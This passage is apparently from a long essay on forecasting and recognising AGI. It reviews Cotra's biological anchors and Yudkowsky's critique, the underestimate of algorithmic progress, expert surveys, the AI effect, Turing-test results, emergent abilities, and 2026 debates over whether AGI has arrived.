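F is the computation used for each second of the model's experience, which is 10^16 FLOP. P is the number of weights, which Cotra puts at about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from experiments on how much data larger networks need. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets useful feedback almost at once, whereas one that runs a company might wait months. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one example per weight, the total is 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or roughly 10^32 FLOP. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

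The sixth anchor replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8, on the grounds that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible brain. The table shows the weight Cotra's report gives each anchor, along with the typical training compute from a summary by Epoch AI. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that even evolution's total compute would not be enough.

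| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The last step is to work out when somebody could afford this. Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together, these rates multiply the effective computation available to a developer by about 2.5 a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that combining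 them with the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* adds that Cotra's conservative settings moved the 50% date to 2090 and her aggressive ones to 2040.

### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the one most like Moravec's argument, and Cotra had little faith in it. She raised it about a thousandfold, partly because models need far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She also allowed for the head start that evolution gives a child. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and Cotra argued that if ten or a hundred times as much computation were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably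 have paid for it already. She therefore gave little probability to totals just above AlphaStar's, which raised the typical figure again, to 10^28 FLOP.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, or a third of one human lifetime of computation, and fell far short of an adult's general ability. That supports Cotra's decision to move the anchor up. The models of 2026 are much closer to the lifetime figure than to most of the other anchors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. This is less than 100 human lifetimes of computation, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.

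Comparing 10^26 with the table requires an estimate of how much methods have improved since 2020, because the table is based on 2020 methods. Cotra's forecast turned out to be most wrong about this improvement.

### Whether biology can give a date at all

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows what evolution needed, but evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's, so this reveals almost nothing about what engineers will need with a method nobody has invented yet.

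Yudkowsky's best argument compares computation with energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in different ways. They also use computation in different ways, and he thinks people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about how each uses it.

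He also doubted that one number could describe progress in algorithms. If better methods only halved the computation needed every two or three years, then programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd because programmers in 2006 didn't have the necessary ideas. Since people would keep looking for methods that needed less computation, he expected AGI well before 2050, by a route that Cotra's model did not describe. He included himself in his criticism of such forecasts, and in the dialogue he brought up his own prediction, made as a teenager in 1999, that superhuman AI would come in about 2020.

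Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's model sets bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it. He reasoned that if training an enormous network would work, AI developers will have either done it or found something cheaper by the time somebody can afford it. New methods would bring the date forward, so they are not an objection to an estimate of the latest likely date. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argued that even some of the extreme amounts of computation in the model would probably become affordable this century.

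This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored unknown methods, but the bound holds only if the brute-force method would work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. A bound of 2052 is also not much use for planning if the event comes in 2030. The report describes its dates as a rough central estimate, so readers who took 2052 as a best guess had not misunderstood it.

### Where the forecast went wrong

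In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation. She assumed about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

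Her figure came mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 72% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test but cannot yet aim at transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find, while frontier methods improve much faster.

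By his account, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected computation and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year, but the real figure was 10.7-fold. Cotra gave the most weight to an anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 10^11 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Starting from 2020, closing that gap would take until 2048 at 2.5-fold a year, the long-run rate her assumptions imply, and until 2031 at 10.7-fold. The dates from this simple calculation are close to those from the full models. Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected rates.

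Ho and colleagues put the rate higher still in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Tests of AI soon become too easy, so the researchers put models and tests on a single scale, using models that had taken several tests to link the tests. Comparing older and newer models, they found that the training computation needed to reach a given point on the scale fell about sixfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of recent AI progress to algorithms.

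These rates allow a 2026 model to be compared with Cotra's table. Suppose the model took 10^26 FLOP to train. At her own rate of progress over six years, training it with 2020 methods would have taken about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a threefold yearly improvement it would have taken 7 × 10^28, and at a sixfold one 5 × 10^30. Today's models would then lie between the lifetime anchor and the brain-sized network that needs the least computation. If they are nearly transformative already, Cotra's low anchors were the best ones. If they still lack something that needs a thousand times more computation, her middle anchors could still prove right.

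A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argues that he is too lenient about the biological part of the forecast. The hard part was estimating how much computation AGI takes, and nobody has confirmed any of Cotra's answers. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, but it fails if one of them has nothing to do with the result. The reply argues that a total made up almost entirely of nematodes should have warned everyone that the method was no longer relevant to its subject. Alexander defends the forecast by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out and that using only the middle one barely changes the date, but two irrelevant numbers can also cancel out, so this doesn't show that the middle one is right.

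The reply also argues that the change Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which raises their ability without a larger main training run. Good evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computation in its main training run than its predecessor. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times more than the one before.

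Kaplan's figures, which IT之家 lists, also show that anyone forecasting ability from the main training run alone would have ranked OpenAI's models wrongly. After that training, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 at predicting text, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

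Whether reasoning models count as a new method or as algorithmic progress depends partly on definitions. They are still large transformers that learn by adjusting weights, and Alexander considers the change too small to have caused much of Cotra's error. But they do more computation for each answer, and an estimate of algorithmic progress based only on training compute, such as a sixfold yearly gain, can include some of the improvement that came from this extra computation. Reasoning looks like a substantial improvement to a known method rather than the unforeseen route Yudkowsky had in mind.

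Yudkowsky has fared better than Cotra on dates. He rejected 2050 as too late and, according to Astral Codex Ten, accepted a bet at even odds on 2030, while Cotra had moved her median date to 2040 by 2022. Cotra has so far fared better on the route, since more computation and steadily better training of neural networks have greatly improved AI. Neither result supports copying the brain, because none of Cotra's anchors involves a brain scan and Yudkowsky expected engineers to need less computation than a brain uses. Nobody yet knows how much training compute AGI takes, so the biological quantities remain untested as predictions of it.

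Newer forecasts mostly do without guesses about the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that estimates the computation needed for an automated programmer from the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, though the forecaster still has to decide what length of task is enough. Forecast dates have also been moving closer. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's middle date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which METR's own team had not expected.

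### What experts say about the route

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several approaches from a list. The survey went to 549 people in four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 replied.

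Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine separate modules for memory, planning and so on) and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42%, artificial neural networks 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Whole brain emulation got 29%, slightly less than "completely unknown" methods. In the AGI group 46% chose emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did, although only 29 of them replied.

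Neural networks, hardware and data, which the experts ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, have since produced the most general systems. That ranking was not terrible, since respondents could choose several approaches and the percentages were close together. But as a group they did not single out deep networks, which were just beginning to win image recognition competitions when the survey took place in 2012 and 2013. It is also too early for a final verdict on the experts' answers, because the machine that Müller and Bostrom described does not yet exist.

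No large survey seems to have repeated their question. The closest recent one is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel on the future of AI research published its report in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered only scaling up current approaches, though news coverage often presented the result as a verdict that the field had reached a dead end. Companies have never relied on scale alone. The answers also don't distinguish respondents who think AGI needs better memory or a new training method from those who think it needs a copied brain, since both would answer "unlikely". The survey predates most of the progress in mathematics and software described earlier, so it is hard to say how many respondents would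 give the same answer now.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The typical respondent expected an emulation, or working computer copy, of a nematode's brain around 2045, a mouse's around 2065 and a human's around 2125. Respondents also put the chance that a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation at only about 40%, though 70.5% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons.

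Experts expect AI by other means much sooner. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The milestone is demanding, since falling short in a single occupation would delay it, and the dates leave out anyone's belief that it will happen later or never.

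Such panels have a record of underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, the typical superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the typical expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This one result is weak evidence about forecasts for dates decades away, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI.

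Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers collectively gave a 50% chance by 2047. When other participants were asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Given these differences, the forecasts are not settled knowledge about when AI will arrive.

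The two surveys are even weaker as a guide to the route. Few AI researchers know how hard it is to scan a brain, and few neuroscientists follow the training of language models closely, so each group is partly guessing about the other's field. The gap between 2050 and 2125 is so wide that both dates could be wrong by decades without changing the order. The order could still reverse if today's methods stall for a long time. AI could also speed up the mapping of brains, and neither survey asked about that.

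## Whether machine intelligence is recognised only after it appears

Checking a forecast of when AGI will arrive requires some way to tell that it has arrived. Some people expect AGI to go unrecognised at first. Critics might raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, tests designed for the expected kind of machine might not measure what another kind can do, or AGI might arrive before there is any sign of it that everybody accepts. Any of these could happen without the others.

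### The AI effect

On his career page, *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler recalls saying in about 1970 that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually misquote this as a remark about artificial intelligence. Tesler was mocking those who define humanity by its intelligence and so refuse to credit a machine, or an animal, with any. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that this was not thinking. Researchers call this habit the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanics in order to stay special.

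Critics who drop a test of intelligence after a machine passes it have a good defence, because the test may turn out to have been a poor one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A program, however, may play well because its designers did the thinking or gave it unlimited practice. Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) likewise suggests that changes in AI tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) adds that most AI research has aimed at tasks that would need intelligence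 if people did them, and engineers keep finding ways to do such tasks without it.

This defence could excuse any change of standard. It is more convincing when critics stated the new standard before a machine met the old one, and when they would apply it to people too. Levine argued in *Cargo Cult AI*, written when GPT-4 was recent, that AGI should reason abstractly, ask why things happen and test hypotheses, and that neural networks would probably never do this without new kinds of algorithm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts heavily against the prediction about abstract reasoning, unless reinforcement learning on reasoning problems counts as a new kind of algorithm. The prediction about scientific inquiry has held up better, since Epoch AI found that models still reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Critics can therefore point to weak research judgement without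 changing Levine's standard, though they would be changing it if they now dismissed mathematical proof as irrelevant.

### The Turing test

For decades, people treated passing the Turing test as the obvious sign of machine intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in its original form with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

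The researchers told some models to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and knows little about the world. Other models received only basic instructions and background information. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each machine for the person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
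|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona passed easily. The result also depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without a persona, so it would meet Turing's figure too. They were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, a very simple program, which missed the figure by only seven points.

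Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they wrote something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human, so a capable machine had to appear less knowledgeable than it was. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That argument is not entirely convincing, because a machine can evidently beat a person by failing to match the interrogator's idea of a machine. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

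Machines passing the Turing test settled very little. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people had long considered passing nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI, yet the best models of 2025 still made mistakes few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Scientific American reported that the achievement barely made the news. This looks like the AI effect, and many people did change their standard after machines passed. But some critics had objected since the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled, and their standard stayed the same.

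### Abilities that tests missed

A test can also fail to detect an ability that a machine already has. One example is GPT-3's few-shot learning, its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay the same. OpenAI measured this ability only after training. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the model scored 76% without examples and 86% with them. The examples showed that the answer had to be a single word, which the passage alone did not make clear. The ability was not a complete surprise, since OpenAI was looking for something like it after GPT-2 had done some tasks it was not specifically trained for.

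Step-by-step prompting took longer to find. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that examples with worked solutions raised a large model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. The model itself was unchanged, so earlier testers had badly underestimated what it could do. Writing out the steps let it do more computation and store intermediate results.

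Such mistakes still happen. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. When the model was set to reason only a little, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

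The makers of ARC-AGI-3 had treated failure on the test as informative. Before any model had solved it, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving it would not show that AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident AGI had not arrived while it remained unsolved. A tester who used only the standard set-up would have found the test unsolved in September, although the model could solve nearly all of it with memory software. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping both set-ups, since the standard one treats every company's model alike and a future AGI ought to manage with its own notes. But more testing won't settle whether to count the memory software as part of the machine.

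In all these cases, testers missed particular abilities for months or a year or two. None of them shows that a complete general intelligence could exist unnoticed, which would require testers to miss many abilities at once.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If large models gain abilities that small ones show no sign of, testing the small ones gives no warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of apparent cases. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply.

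Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness with which language models seemed to gain abilities came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with most digits correct, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. They also made ordinary vision networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher metric.

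Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of success is p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

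When the model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it gets only one and a half more steps right on average, but its success on the whole task rises more than fivefold. At an accuracy of 0.50, it would usually score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, and a tester might conclude that it had no ability. A tester who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming.

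Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about the cause of the jumps in most cases. But people who use a model often care about the whole task, because a program with one wrong line in ten may not run. For them the jump is real, even if its cause is gradual. The dispute is therefore partly about what "emergent" should mean. The factual question is whether anyone could have predicted the jump, and the answer seems to vary. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss at predicting text falls below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit. Smooth metrics also help predict only those abilities that somebody thought to measure.

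### Warning before arrival

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI would make people agree it was close. He started from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm, besides alerting people to a fire, makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would make it socially acceptable to act in the same way.

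Yudkowsky doubted that experts would see AGI coming. He cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it two years later, and Enrico Fermi, who was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and built one three years later. Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong. His story about a conference panel is more even-handed. He asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd forecast held for its two years, but models reached about 90% later in 2019. Language models controlling a humanoid robot in 2026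 still had difficulty with dishes.

Trends have given more warning than a reader of Yudkowsky's essay might expect. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls with training compute C roughly as C^−0.05 if the model's size and data grow to match, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI used a similar law to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such laws predict loss better than they predict particular skills.

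METR's time horizons come closer to measuring useful work. In March 2025 METR estimated that these horizons were doubling every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a horizon of about six hours, well short of the 27 hours METR reported on its newer tasks. Anyone who took the trend seriously would have expected major progress, but less than occurred.

Progress on individual tests comes with much less warning. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that scores on his first ARC test took four years to rise from 0% to 5%, before OpenAI's o3 model reached 75.7% in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 for an OpenAI model released in July 2026 and 99.95% for one released in September. The memory software may account for part of that rise, but Astra's score without it, 62.7%, was still a very large jump. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need more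 moves than people, but Astra needed fewer than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

The trends count against the claim that nobody could have known, but Yudkowsky's main claim was about agreement, and events have supported it. OpenAI and Microsoft once had something like a formal alarm. Under an agreement they revised in October 2025, a panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that it has become a marketing term.

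### Whether AGI has already arrived

Brockman made these remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expects people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time. He is predicting late recognition, and he has an interest in the answer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows, which hardly suggests that it had met that definition.

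Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. ARC Prize had promised that if a model solved its test, it would call this a major milestone but not AGI, and it did so with Astra.

The most careful argument that AGI is already here appeared earlier, in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Like Turing, they argue from behaviour, and they add that people credit one another with intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. They sort this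 evidence into tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The lowest tier includes ordinary conversation, and the expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems. They judged that models had met both. The highest tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make either. The Riemann proof, nine months later, arguably belongs there, although a mathematician guided it.

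Chen and colleagues also argue that AGI does not need a body, goals of its own or human efficiency at learning. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. These are mostly arguments about how to define AGI. ARC Prize, for example, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Chen and colleagues and ARC Prize could accept every test result and still disagree about a model that learns slowly. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they define AGI by what people can do but dismiss the tasks that need a body as a human bias. He is right, though they could fix the inconsistency by explicitly restricting their definition to intellectual work.

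Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good test scores do not establish it. Much of their case rests on findings that new experiments can confirm or overturn. They cite medical studies in which models gave fluent but faulty reasoning after small changes to the input, and a comparison in which models judged news sources much as people did but stayed confident when the evidence was thin. They also dismissed AI solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, and described models as poor at long chains of reasoning. Both claims are hard to maintain after the Riemann proof.

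For other critics, no amount of good behaviour would be enough. Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, revives the example of a giant look-up table and adds that knowing where an answer came from is proper evidence. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of a language model, statistical prediction of tokens, already explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Maudlin's point is a good reason for caution about unfamiliar systems. Vannacci's argument is too broad, because it would apply to any machine whose general operating principles are known, and engineers will know those of every machine they build. He allows that AGI is possible, but asks for behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This comes close to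 turning the AI effect into a rule, because a machine could be brilliant at everything and still not meet that standard.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. This assumes that building AGI requires such a model. If engineers can reach general ability by training on text and rewards, they do not need to model a human mind. The essay also argues that audits of testing methods undermine the evidence from benchmarks, which is a factual claim about particular tests.

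### Scores and goals

A numerical definition makes some of these disagreements easier to pinpoint. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7% for reasoning about new problems, and 0% for storing long-term memories.

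The zero for memory reflects a real limitation, but how much it should count is a choice. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90% and fall short of AGI, even if saved notes let it do most jobs. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did. As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no scores for newer models.

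Google DeepMind's scheme uses levels instead of a percentage. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, it compares a system with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI beats the median skilled person, and "expert" AGI beats 90% of them. The 2025 version placed current systems at "emerging" AGI, one level below competent. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people in general, who are mostly not skilled at any given task, so a model could meet their standard but not DeepMind's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychologists had a similar dispute about general intelligence in people, which AI researchers have largely repeated without referring to it.

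Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think a better definition would not solve the problem. They argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, in which people who want different things seem to share a goal. A definition based on economic value, like OpenAI's, and one based on a wide range of mental abilities reflect different views of what is worth building, and researchers cannot use test scores to choose between them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue specific goals and say whom each would benefit. They are also wary of tests such as ARC, because the publicity around them encourages developers to aim for the top score.

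Their advice would make machine intelligence easier to recognise in one respect. An experiment can test whether a model can learn a new office procedure and still follow it a month later, and people who disagree about AGI can accept the result, although it would not settle whether to call the machine AGI.
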